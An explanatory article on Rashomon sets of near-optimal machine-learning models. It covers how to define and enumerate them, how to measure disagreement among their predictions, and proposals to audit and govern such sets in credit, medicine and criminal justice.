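# Governing sets of near-optimal machine-learning models instead of single models

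## What is a set of near-optimal models, and how would one govern it?

Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use machine-learning models to score people, for example by estimating how likely an applicant is to default, a patient to need care or a defendant to reoffend. Developers usually train many candidate models and keep only the most accurate. On most tasks of this kind, several of the discarded models predict almost as well. Researchers call the full collection of nearly-best models the Rashomon set. Since about 2020, some computer scientists and legal scholars have argued that auditors, regulators and firms should examine the whole set as well as the model in use.

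A lender may have several credit models of similar accuracy to choose from. In 2018 FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released a dataset for a competition, with 23 facts about each borrower's credit history and a record of who defaulted. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on it. Six of the seven classified between 72.0 and 73.8 per cent of held-out borrowers correctly, and each model's accuracy varied by two or three points depending on which borrowers were held out. The researchers then scrambled one variable at a time and measured the rise in prediction loss, which the last three columns below show for three of the models.

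| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries, last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of the variables) | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model (a sum of sub-scores) | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

Accuracy gives the lender almost no reason to prefer one of these three models. The logistic regression relies heavily on how much of their credit people have drawn, but the scrambling test detects no use of that figure by the additive model. The test is rough because scrambling a variable understates its role when a correlated variable carries the same information. If the lender deploys the additive model, its applicants will never learn that the other two existed.

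### The definition

Training means searching, by computer, for a model that does well on past cases. The developer first settles on a model class, F, which is the range of models the search may consider: all decision trees with at most ten leaves, for instance. A loss function, L, gives each model f a number for how badly it predicts, and the simplest such number is the share of cases the model gets wrong. Because a flexible model can memorise the cases it trained on, developers keep some cases back, and the share of those that the model gets wrong is its test error. The tolerance, ε (epsilon), is how much worse than the best model a model may be and still count as good. The Rashomon set is then

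R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε}

or, in words, every model in the class whose loss exceeds the lowest loss in the class by no more than ε. If the best model errs on 27 per cent of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, every model in F with an error of 28 per cent or less belongs.

No theorem fixes the tolerance ε, so someone has to decide how much less accurate than the best model an alternative may be. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3 per cent as typical. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) uses a much stricter sense of equal accuracy, with 97.8989 and 97.8990 as its example. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, a tolerance of one percentage point admits models that make up to 1,000 more mistakes a year than the best one.

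The set also depends on the data used to compute L. Much of the formal work uses the data in hand, but a lender cares about future applicants. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish the set one can compute from a "true" set defined on the whole population, which nobody observes. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) loosens the definition further by grouping two models together if they come within a threshold of each other on every measure in a chosen list, whatever class or dataset they come from. That is closer to how firms choose models, but model A can be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart, so an auditor would still need a fixed reference model like the one in the formula above.

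For neural networks and other large model classes, nobody can list every near-optimal model. A firm has only a candidate pool, meaning the near-optimal models its developers have trained. Researchers also use such pools in place of the full set, and *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) defines an "empirical Rashomon set" of m models for this purpose. A pool can represent the full set poorly, and its contents depend on the tools used to build it. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) ran two automated model-building packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. AutoGluon produced larger and more varied pools, while H2O produced compact ones whose members differed markedly more in their predictions. Two lenders with identical data could therefore give an auditor quite different evidence because they used different software.

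Model multiplicity is the existence of many near-optimal models for one task. When those models give the same person different predictions, this is called predictive multiplicity. Models can also differ when their predictions agree. Black and colleagues cite an experiment in which two credit models made identical predictions on every case, but one was explained in terms of gender and the other in terms of income and tax payments.

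### How the idea reached policy

The idea of a set of near-optimal models began with Breiman (2001), who warned statisticians that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, for example, and many of the resulting equations will generally fit within 1 per cent of the best one while pointing to different variables as important. After removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training data, Breiman could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. A small neural network, trained 100 times from different random starting weights, reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. He named the effect after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses tell a court very different stories about one death.

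Breiman criticized statisticians who fit one equation, find that it fits, and conclude that it shows how nature works. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin restates his argument that if many equations fit equally well, the statistician cannot determine which of them generated the data. One fix Breiman offered was to combine many models into one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici replied in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) that this may only move the problem to the combined models, since many different combinations may also fit well. They preferred to ask how much a variable matters across an entire class of well-performing models, which made the set itself the object of study.

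All of this work concerned explanation. In 2020, Marx, Calmon and Ustun turned to the treatment of people. They introduced the term predictive multiplicity and measured how often near-optimal classifiers conflict over individuals. Black and colleagues worked out what that means for American credit law, and Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) did the same for the EU's AI Act in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. They read the Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. (The Act calls the party that builds a system its provider and the party that uses it the deployer.) The literature is still small. Ganesh and colleagues searched two research databases for their 2025 review and found 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme.

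### Where the alternatives come from

Each decision made in building a model can lead to a different model. Developers choose which past cases to train on, which features to include and which hyperparameters to use. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training starts, such as the maximum depth of a tree. Developers also pick a random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the starting weights of a neural network. Ganesh and colleagues sort such choices by how deliberate they are. Adding a penalty for unfairness is intentional, picking seed 42 is arbitrary, and following conventions, such as using popular model types and widely copied default settings, falls in between. Conventions deserve more attention than they get, because firms that follow the same ones will train similar models, and their candidate pools will then cover only a small part of the set of near-optimal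 models.

Two of the forks fit the formal definition badly. One is the data sample, because R(ε) holds the dataset fixed, but a slightly different sample of borrowers would have produced different models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) therefore treats variation in the training data as a source of arbitrariness in addition to the set.

The other is the target, the outcome that the model predicts. A lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as "default", and changing the answer changes L itself. Black and colleagues leave target choice out of their account for this reason. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) includes it because models with different targets can serve the same practical purpose. The paper's test case was data from an American programme that offered extra care to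 high-risk patients. The health system had predicted patients' future costs, and since Black patients incur lower costs at the same level of need, the scores favoured healthier white patients. Predicting health directly would have avoided much of the disparity. On these data, the choice of target could produce more multiplicity than the choice among near-optimal models of a single target. A regulator who compared only cost-predicting models might well have missed the best remedy.

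The most obvious reason that many models perform about equally well is limited data. Suppose the lender tests a model on 1,000 borrowers and finds it 73 per cent accurate. The standard error is √(0.73 × 0.27 / 1,000), about 1.4 percentage points, so the test cannot reliably distinguish this model from one that is truly a point better. With 100,000 borrowers the standard error falls to 0.14 points, and many models that seemed tied can be told apart. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, calls this the statistical source of multiplicity and notes that it would vanish with unlimited data. Other sources would remain. If nobody has measured a variable that matters, more rows of the same table will not reveal it, and a neural network's loss function has many separate low points of similar depth however large the dataset.

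Noise in the outcomes has a less direct effect. Borrowers default, for example, because of illnesses and lay-offs that no application form records. Rudin and colleagues, drawing on a proof by Semenova and others for specific cases, describe how such noise can lead to a large set of near-optimal models. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from one sample to the next, so performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases, and complicated models overfit. Developers notice this and switch to a simpler model class, where a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. Outcomes in credit, bail and much of medicine are noisy in this way.

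Some tasks have small sets of near-optimal models, for example those where a complicated rule determines every label without noise. Accounts conflict over tasks with well-separated categories, such as reading handwritten digits. Rudin and colleagues consider the Rashomon effect large there because almost any method works, while Parikh considers multiplicity reduced. Both can be right if a great many models succeed and nearly all of them give the same answers, and only the answers matter to someone awaiting a decision.

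A lender should not expect better technology to end the ties either. Models close enough to the best possible predictor must agree with it, so conflicts between them would disappear, but Black and colleagues point out that real models are far from that limit. They add that developers tend to gain accuracy by moving to more flexible models, whose individual predictions vary more with the seed and the sample, so multiplicity can rise along with accuracy.

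### Auditing, disclosing and selecting

Set-level governance, as Hsu and colleagues call it, would change what people do at three stages of a model's lifecycle where they now usually work with only one model.

The first step is to select the models. By default, developers pick the most accurate candidate. Black and colleagues propose that they instead write down a "meta-rule" that any acceptable model must satisfy. In their loan example, a model must have accuracy above 95 per cent, use only features drawn from recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The developer keeps every model that passes and records the reasons for each requirement, along with the money, staff and data available, so that an outsider can judge whether the search was reasonably thorough. If several models pass, the firm needs another rule for turning their predictions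 into one decision.

An auditor of the lender's deployed model measures its error and its disparity, such as the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose the gap is eight points. From that number alone, the auditor cannot tell whether the lender was careless or had no better model available. If the gap ranges from three to nine points across the set, carelessness seems more likely. A range from seven to nine suggests instead that the lender had little room to reduce the gap. Rudin and colleagues add that access to the full set makes it possible to verify a claim that no fairer model of similar accuracy exists, which can determine liability under American discrimination law.

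Disclosure today also concerns the deployed model. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons, which they take from the model they use. Frohnapfel and colleagues want providers under the AI Act to search for models of comparable accuracy and tell deployers where their predictions conflict. A loan officer could then see that comparable models disagree about an applicant and review the file by hand.

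### The dispute over whether to do it

Black and colleagues argue that the existence of many equally accurate models creates both an opportunity and a problem. A developer can often make a model fairer, simpler or more robust without losing accuracy, but choosing one model over another becomes harder to justify. Lenders could once defend a refusal by saying that they had used the most accurate model, as long as everyone assumed there was only one. An applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted can fairly ask why the lender used the other. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale had earlier reported that, among 500,000 files, 29 per cent of consumers had scores differing by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. Black and colleagues suggest that much of that spread is probably predictive multiplicity. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) draws on philosophy of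 science to argue that models that fit the evidence equally well have equal epistemic justification, and so do their conflicting predictions, unless the decision-maker has good reason to think the chosen model superior.

Rudin and colleagues are more optimistic. They call the set a "treasure trove" and the habit of returning a single model "too narrow". Their best evidence is that the set often contains a simple model. On the FICO data, a decision tree with seven leaves reaches about 72 per cent accuracy, level with the boosted trees and the neural network. This argument requires much weaker assumptions than the one about justification. It holds if the set contains one model that is better in some respect other than accuracy, even if no applicant's prediction changes.

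Hsu and colleagues call the set of near-optimal models "the natural policy object" in realistic governance scenarios. Firms already generate these models whenever they tune hyperparameters, vary seeds or test fairness constraints, and regulators or internal teams could query, compare and stress-test them. Hsu and colleagues do not want firms to publish the whole set, because each additional model released reveals more about the training data.

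One objection to governing sets of models is that only the deployed model affects people, so regulators should measure its errors and harms and ignore the alternatives. Ganesh and colleagues partly agree, writing that Rashomon sets matter only where choosing another model would change real outcomes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, observes that the literature documents differences in model outputs but generally does not test whether they persist once a human makes the decision. Black and colleagues concede that an alternative model favouring a given person always exists in theory, but say that whether anyone could reasonably find it is a separate question.

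Proponents answer that deploying a model is itself a decision, which developers often make without knowing they had a choice. Looking only at the result hides this. Their answer seems right, but it does not show that the choice was a bad one. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) reject the charge of arbitrariness outright. They argue that picking a near-optimal model is not arbitrary because the model serves the decision-maker's purposes, although using it everywhere may be unfair for other reasons.

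They also doubt that the set of models is the right set to look at, because when places are scarce, what counts is who gets them. There are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. In their small illustration, ten people compete for five places, six of the ten are qualified, and a good selection includes four of those six. Sixty selections meet that standard. Two models from the Rashomon set, each awarding places to its five top scorers, produce two of these 60.

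## How can the set be found?

A lender cannot train every possible model and keep the good ones. With only ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four or less. Researchers use three alternatives. For some simple model classes, an algorithm can list every near-optimal model by ruling out large groups of bad models without examining each one. For any class, developers can retrain many times and keep the models that do well. For questions about extremes, such as how small a disparity could be, a solver can sometimes compute the answer without listing the models.

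### Listing every near-optimal tree

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, were the first to list the complete set for decision trees with few leaves. (A leaf is an end point of the tree, where it gives its prediction.) Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, needs a table of past cases in which every feature is a yes-or-no question, a tolerance ε and a penalty λ for each leaf. It scores a tree by

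objective = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

and lower is better. A tree belongs to the set if its objective is at most (1 + ε) times the best one.

The COMPAS data, a common benchmark in this field, cover about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. In one experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues, with a penalty of λ = 0.01 per leaf, the best tree has three leaves and misclassifies 34.6 per cent of people. Its objective is 0.346 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.376, so a tolerance of 5 per cent puts the threshold at 0.395.

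TreeFARMS first runs an existing solver to find the best tree, which fixes the threshold. It then grows trees from the top, one question at a time. For each unfinished tree, it computes the lowest objective the tree could still reach by adding the errors in the settled leaves to the penalty for all leaves so far, and assuming the unsettled leaves have no errors. For example, if an unfinished tree has four leaves and the settled ones already misclassify 36 per cent of people, its objective cannot fall below 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. This is above the threshold of 0.395, so the algorithm discards the tree and everything that could grow from it. Computer scientists call this branch and bound. When people with identical features had different outcomes, any tree must misclassify some of them. TreeFARMS adds these unavoidable errors too, which makes the bound tighter.

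The remaining set can still be enormous, with about 10¹² trees on COMPAS when λ = 0.005 and the tolerance is 15 per cent. TreeFARMS saves space by storing branches and the ways they combine instead of whole trees. Users can check every tree against any other criterion if the full list fits in memory, or draw random trees from the stored structure if it does not.

The list is complete only for this narrow class. Someone has to cut a variable such as age into questions like "under 25?", and trees that would have split at 27 are left out. More questions or deeper trees also make the search exponentially harder. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces an algorithm, PRAXIS, that needs less computation but doesn't guarantee a complete list. For each unsettled part of a tree, PRAXIS quickly builds a fairly good subtree and uses its objective in place of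 the error-free ideal. If the objectives of the quick subtrees on the two sides of a split add up to more than the threshold allows, PRAXIS drops the split. This prunes far more, but a better subtree than the quick one may exist, so PRAXIS sometimes drops a split that would have led to a member of the set. To limit such losses, whenever it finds a better subtree on one side, it searches the other side again with a looser limit.

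The table gives computing time and peak memory for trees of depth up to five, with λ = 0.02 and a tolerance of 3 per cent. SORTeD is newer than TreeFARMS and also finds the complete set. A dash means the algorithm needed more than 90 hours or 200 gigabytes.

| Data | Cases | Yes-or-no features | PRAXIS | TreeFARMS | SORTeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 s, 0.13 GB | 65 s, 3.7 GB | 7 s, 0.16 GB |
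| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 0.8 s, 0.29 GB | 553 s, 28 GB | 683 s, 1.1 GB |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | 26 s, 0.25 GB | – | 18 hours, 14 GB |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 s, 0.28 GB | – | 34 hours, 22 GB |
| Higgs | 11 million | 84 | 40 minutes, 22 GB | – | – |

Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the threshold. On 22 datasets where the researchers could compare its output with a complete list, it found at least 98.4 per cent of the members on average, and virtually all of them on most datasets. Heile and colleagues think the missing trees are unlikely to change the results of later analyses. That seems right for averages over the set, but it is less safe if an auditor wants the single tree with the smallest disparity, since that tree could be missing. No complete list exists for the Higgs data, so nobody can check how many trees PRAXIS missed there.

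### Retraining many times

For boosted trees, neural networks and most other models in commercial use, developers have to settle for a candidate pool. They find the best model they can, retrain it many times with different seeds, hyperparameters and samples of the training data, and keep every model whose accuracy is within ε of the best. This works with any model class and needs no special software.

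Frohnapfel and colleagues tested which of these variations matter. They built a synthetic dataset in which half of the cases lie in a region where the two outcomes are completely mixed, so near-optimal models ought to split evenly over them. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases, varying only the settings and the seed, and the trees behaved much alike even in the mixed region. They then trained only 200 trees, each on a bootstrap sample of 800 cases drawn at random from the 8,000 with repeats allowed. These trees came much closer to the true level of conflict. On American census data about employment, the pool with fixed training data also showed the fewest conflicts, and the pattern held in nearly all their tests with other datasets and model classes. A firm that varies only the seed will therefore probably report too little disagreement.

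They also compared retraining with a complete list of near-optimal trees for COMPAS. TreeFARMS found more than two million such trees, which disagreed about 52 per cent of people, a measure called ambiguity. A pool of 500 trees retrained on bootstrapped data had an ambiguity of 48 per cent. The pool therefore identified about 92 per cent as many people with conflicting predictions, with less than a four-thousandth as many trees.

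This is compatible with the conclusion of Xin and colleagues that such methods find "at best a tiny sliver" of the set, because the two teams counted different things. On a small benchmark called Monk2, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, while a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees in the same time, and most of the trees from the sampling methods were not near-optimal. But a few hundred varied trees can disagree about nearly everyone on whom the full set disagrees, even though they leave out almost all of its trees. Retraining is therefore a good way to flag applicants whose result depends on the choice of model, but a poor way to find a rare model with some wanted property.

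The methods also weight models differently. A complete list counts every tree equally, however unusual, while retraining favours the trees that ordinary training tends to produce. This affects any measure based on the share of models that disagree. On COMPAS, the retrained pool overstated the number of people over whom the trees were badly split, and on European Social Survey data it tended to understate it. Neither weighting is obviously right, so a firm that reports such shares should also describe how it built the pool.

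Finding two near-optimal models that disagree about an applicant proves that the set contains a conflict, but finding 500 that agree does not rule one out, as Frohnapfel and colleagues caution. Suppose that a retraining procedure produces a model that rejects the applicant in one run out of a thousand, on average. The chance that 500 independent runs all miss such a model is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. It takes about 3,000 runs to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. Even then, the runs can find only models that this procedure can produce. If it never varies the training data, more runs will not find a model that depends on a different sample.

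Training a large neural network hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, but dropout can sample networks without retraining. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several methods for particular model classes. The developer takes one trained network, switches off a random selection of its internal units and keeps the altered network if its loss stays within the tolerance. Repeating this gives many models from one training run. However, they are all variations on one network and one training sample, so the pool can easily miss near-optimal networks that work quite differently.

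### Searching several model classes at once

Most of these methods search only one model class, but developers rarely know in advance which class will do best. Ewald and colleagues define a set that spans several classes and compare every model with the best one across all of them. They call it a CASHomon set, after "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization" (CASH), the usual name for searching over classes and settings together.

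The obvious way to build the set is to try many settings for every class. The researchers drew 8,000 random settings for each of up to six classes and trained each setting 100 times on different parts of the data, or 4.8 million training runs for one dataset. Their algorithm, TruVaRImp, is meant to avoid most of that work. It uses the settings tried so far to predict the loss of each untried setting, with a margin of uncertainty. If the whole margin lies below the threshold, the setting goes into the set, and if it lies above, the setting stays out. The algorithm then trains the setting expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty the most. Because the threshold depends on the best model, which is unknown at the start, the algorithm has to narrow down the best model at the same time.

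On average over the test datasets, TruVaRImp sorted settings into members and non-members more accurately than random trials or an ordinary search for the single best model. It still finds only part of the full set, because the training algorithm returns only its highest-scoring model for each setting and misses near-optimal models that no setting produces.

### Going straight to the extremes

To learn how far approval rates could differ between men and women among all near-optimal models, an auditor needs only two of them, the one that favours men most and the one that favours women most. An optimisation solver can look for these directly if the training problem can be written as equations and constraints.

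*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) used this approach to measure conflict among linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. The method first finds the linear classifier with the fewest training errors. Then, for each person in the data, it finds the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite prediction. If this classifier's error rate is 1.3 percentage points higher than the best one's, the person's prediction can change at any tolerance of 1.3 points or more. One search per person therefore gives the ambiguity for every tolerance. On COMPAS, ambiguity was 44 per cent at a tolerance of one point.

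A solver that runs out of time still returns a lower and an upper limit on the answer, whereas a candidate pool gives only a lower limit on ambiguity. Optimisation can therefore prove that near-optimal models agree about someone, at least within the model class and on the available data.

Counting errors exactly is hard for a solver, so many researchers have used a smoother measure of loss instead. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) list five such methods in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* and argue that these tend to underestimate the size of the set. Their own method counts actual errors. They applied it to scoring systems, which add up whole-number points as many medical risk scores do, and to decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

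The first step is to find the lowest possible error. The solver then minimises the difference between two groups in the rate of positive predictions, while holding the error within the tolerance and the model below a chosen size. A further run maximises the same difference. Together, the runs produce two models and a proof that no model in the class, within those limits, has a difference outside the range between theirs. This makes the method useful in searches for less discriminatory models, but it does not show how many models lie near either end of the range or how a typical one behaves. Each new question also needs new runs.

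The runs require a lot of computation. Langlade and colleagues allowed each one an hour of processor time and 36 gigabytes of memory, and some needed up to five rounds before the solver could prove its answer. To keep the computation manageable, they trained on only 500 records at a time, from datasets with up to 32,561.

The small samples weaken one of their strongest conclusions. On Taiwanese credit-card data, they looked at scoring systems with at most nine non-zero coefficients and a tolerance of 10 per cent (defined below). They report that every such model would, on average, predict default more often for women than for men, by between 0.9 and 12.4 percentage points, and they call this discrimination "certifiably inevitable". But the solver's proof holds only for the 500 people in a sample, and those figures are averages over five random samples. The lower figure had a standard deviation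 of 10.8 points, so in at least one sample some near-optimal model must have predicted default more often for men.

### Who fixes the tolerance, the metric and the model class?

Before using any of these methods, someone has to choose a tolerance, a metric and a model class. At present, the developer usually makes these choices, which can change the result a great deal.

Researchers define a tolerance of 5 per cent in different ways. The table applies three of these definitions to the best COMPAS tree described above, which misclassifies 34.6 per cent of 6,907 people. Predicting the more common outcome for everyone would misclassify 46.3 per cent. The alternative tree has the same number of leaves as the best one.

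| What the 5 per cent refers to | Convention of | Extra error allowed | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Frohnapfel and colleagues | 5.0 points | 345 |
| Share of the best tree's objective | Xin and colleagues | 1.9 points | 130 |
| Share of the distance from the best model's error to that of predicting the more common outcome for everyone | Langlade and colleagues | 0.6 points | 40 |

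If a regulator wrote "within 5 per cent of the best model" into a rule without saying 5 per cent of what, firms could choose between sets that differ more than eightfold in the mistakes they permit.

A wider tolerance can only add models to the set, so it can raise ambiguity but never lower it. A firm that wants to report little conflict therefore has a reason to set the tolerance low. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) concludes that the arbitrariness of predictions within the set changes drastically with the tolerance and the dataset, and advises companies to choose the tolerance carefully. Marx and colleagues suggest making it wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model will turn out best in use, which a developer can judge from confidence intervals for the error on new cases. Developers can also use their method to plot ambiguity against every tolerance. Publishing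 that curve would make it harder for a firm to hide conflict by picking a low tolerance.

A model can be near-optimal by one metric and not by another, so the choice of metric affects which models are in the set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) collected near-optimal models separately by their loss, by how well they rank people by risk, and by how closely their predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The amount of conflict between the models' predictions varied considerably across the three measures. In one example from Xin and colleagues, the decision tree that scored best on the accuracy objective was a single leaf that gave everyone the same prediction. When they gave the two outcomes equal weight, the best tree had six leaves.

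On the FICO credit data, Rudin and colleagues found that a seven-leaf tree was about as accurate as boosted trees. Ewald and colleagues instead used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, and looked for models within 5 per cent of the best score. Their search returned 288 boosted-tree models, 33 logistic regressions and 18 models of other kinds, including ten ordinary decision trees, but none of the sparse trees produced by the solver on which TreeFARMS builds. A seven-leaf tree can give only seven different probabilities, which is probably a greater disadvantage under the Brier score than under accuracy.

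Whether a model counts as near-optimal depends on the best model in the class searched. TreeFARMS compares sparse trees with the best sparse tree, so it always returns a set, even on a task where every sparse tree is mediocre. When Ewald and colleagues compared all classes, only neural networks came within the tolerance on a dataset of car evaluations, while every class did on COMPAS. Disparities also depend on the class. At the strictest tolerance that Langlade and colleagues tried on the Taiwanese data, the gap between men and women ranged from 16 points in one direction to 6 in the other for scoring systems with up to 15 non-zero coefficients. For decision diagrams with up to seven decision nodes, it ranged from 28 points in one direction to 19 in the other. A firm that searched only scoring systems could truthfully report the narrower range.

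A complete list of near-optimal models settles a question only for the model class it covers. Even if two million sparse trees all approve an applicant, an equally accurate neural network may reject her.

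## How often do equally accurate models disagree about a person?

Suppose a lender tests three models on ten past applicants whose outcomes it knows. Model A is wrong about applicants 1 and 2, model B about 3 and 4, and model C about 5 and 6, while all three are right about the other four. Each model is 80 per cent accurate, yet the three don't all agree about six of the ten applicants. Any two models disagree about four applicants, because each correctly predicts the two that the other gets wrong.

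Now suppose that all three models are wrong about applicants 1 and 2 and right about everyone else. Each is still 80 per cent accurate, but they never disagree. An auditor therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone how many people's results depend on the choice of model, and has to compare the predictions person by person.

### Measures of disagreement

Ganesh and colleagues list 24 measures of multiplicity in their review, and researchers have proposed more since. The six in the table cover most of what an auditor would want to know about individual predictions. In the formulas, n is the number of models in the set, n₁ the number that approve a given person, and n₀ the number that reject them. The example values are for the case where the three models err on different people.

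| Measure | Describes | Formula | Value in the example | Effect of adding models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | All the people in a dataset | Share of people with both n₀ and n₁ above zero | 0.6 | Can rise but not fall |
| Discrepancy | All the people in a dataset | Largest share of people on whom any one other model differs from the deployed model | 0.4 | Can rise but not fall |
| Conflict ratio | One person | min(n₀, n₁) / n | 1/3 for six people, 0 for four | Can rise or fall |
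| δ-ambiguity | All the people in a dataset | Share of people whose conflict ratio is above δ | 0.6 at δ = 0.3, 0 at δ = 0.4 | Can rise or fall if δ is above 0 |
| Self-consistency | One person | 1 − 2n₀n₁ / (n(n − 1)) | 1/3 for six people, 1 for four | Can rise or fall |
| Rashomon capacity | One person | 2^C (C is explained below) | 2 for six people, 1 for four | Can rise but not fall |

Marx and colleagues introduced two measures, ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of applicants whose prediction would change under at least one other near-optimal model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender replaced its deployed model with one other near-optimal model. In the example, replacing A with B changes four of the ten predictions. Six people's predictions depend on which model the lender uses, but no single replacement changes all six.

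Ambiguity counts a person whom one model in two million rejects the same as a person over whom the models split evenly. Frohnapfel and colleagues therefore propose the conflict ratio, the share of models that make the minority prediction. It runs from 0, when every model agrees, to 0.5, when half approve and half reject. A deployer can compute it for a new applicant without knowing whether the applicant will repay. Their δ-ambiguity counts the people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level, δ. Setting δ to 0 gives ordinary ambiguity, while setting it to 0.4 counts only people over whom the models split almost evenly.

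Self-consistency is the probability that two randomly drawn models agree about a person. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula by counting pairs. If n₀ of n models predict one outcome and n₁ predict the other, there are n(n − 1) ways to draw one model and then another, and 2n₀n₁ of those draws produce a disagreement. For each of the six contested applicants, one model disagrees with the other two, so self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 1 × 2)/(3 × 2) = 1/3. The average over all ten applicants is 0.6, which matches the earlier finding that any two models disagree about 40 per cent of the applicants.

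The lowest possible self-consistency depends on the number of models. It is 1/3 with three models, about 0.495 with 101, and approaches 0.5 as the number grows, so figures from pools of very different sizes are hard to compare. Cooper and colleagues define self-consistency over every model that a training process would produce from different samples of data, including the less accurate ones. Measuring it for near-optimal models therefore requires filtering the models by accuracy first.

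All of these measures use final yes-or-no predictions. Most models first produce a probability, which the lender compares with a cut-off. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, point out that this can exaggerate disagreement. If one model puts the chance of default at 49 per cent and another at 51 per cent, they almost agree, but a cut-off of 50 per cent turns this into opposite predictions. Their own measure uses the probabilities directly:

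C = max over w of min over q of Σ wᵢ × KL(pᵢ, q)

Here pᵢ is the set of probabilities that model i gives for one person's possible outcomes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure (in bits) of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For any weighting w of the models, q is the prediction with the smallest weighted average distance from theirs. C is that average distance under the weighting that makes it largest. The capacity, which is 2 to the power C, ranges from 1, when all the models give identical probabilities, to the number of possible outcomes, when for each outcome some model gives a probability of 100 per cent. Two models at 49 and 51 per cent give a capacity of 1.0002. At 10 and 90 per cent the capacity is 1.44, and at 0 and 100 per cent it is 2. Hsu and Calmon prove that for a yes-or-no outcome, two models from the set are always enough to determine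 the capacity, however many models the set contains.

Even when capacity is low, equally accurate models can lead to different decisions about someone whose probability is close to the cut-off. If a lender rejects everyone above 50 per cent, an applicant whom one model scores at 49 and another at 51 gets the loan only under the first model. Capacity therefore suits cases where a person reads the score and weighs it with other evidence, and ambiguity or the conflict ratio suits automatic cut-offs.

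The last column of the table matters if regulators require firms to report these numbers. A firm that trained 20 models will tend to look better on ambiguity than an otherwise similar one that trained 500, although it has searched less. The conflict ratio does not have this bias, but a firm could lower it by filling the pool with near-copies of the deployed model. The two kinds of measure can also differ greatly for the same set. Suppose that, for every person, exactly one of a set's 1,000 models disagrees with the rest. Ambiguity is then 100 per cent, but two randomly drawn models have a 99.8 per cent chance of agreeing about any given person.

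### How far accuracy limits disagreement

When a decision has two possible outcomes and two models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose model 1 errs on a share e₁ of people, model 2 errs on a share e₂, and both err on a share s. The share on which they disagree is

d = e₁ + e₂ − 2s

because the people about whom both are wrong appear in both error rates but cause no disagreement. Since s cannot be negative, d is at most e₁ + e₂. Two models with the same error e can therefore differ on at most a share 2e of cases, and they reach this limit only if they never make the same mistake. In the example, d is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.4 when the models err on different people, and 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0 when they err on the same two.

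Marx and colleagues prove the same limit for a whole set. A model in the set errs at most ε more often than the best one, so discrepancy is at most twice the best model's error plus ε. The limit is therefore looser when the best model is less accurate. If the best model errs on 1 per cent of cases, a model within 0.1 percentage points of it can disagree with it on at most 2.1 per cent. The best sparse tree for the COMPAS data on reoffending errs on 34.6 per cent of people, so a model within one percentage point of it could disagree with it on up to about 70 per cent. Error rates in credit, hiring and criminal justice are closer to those in the second example.

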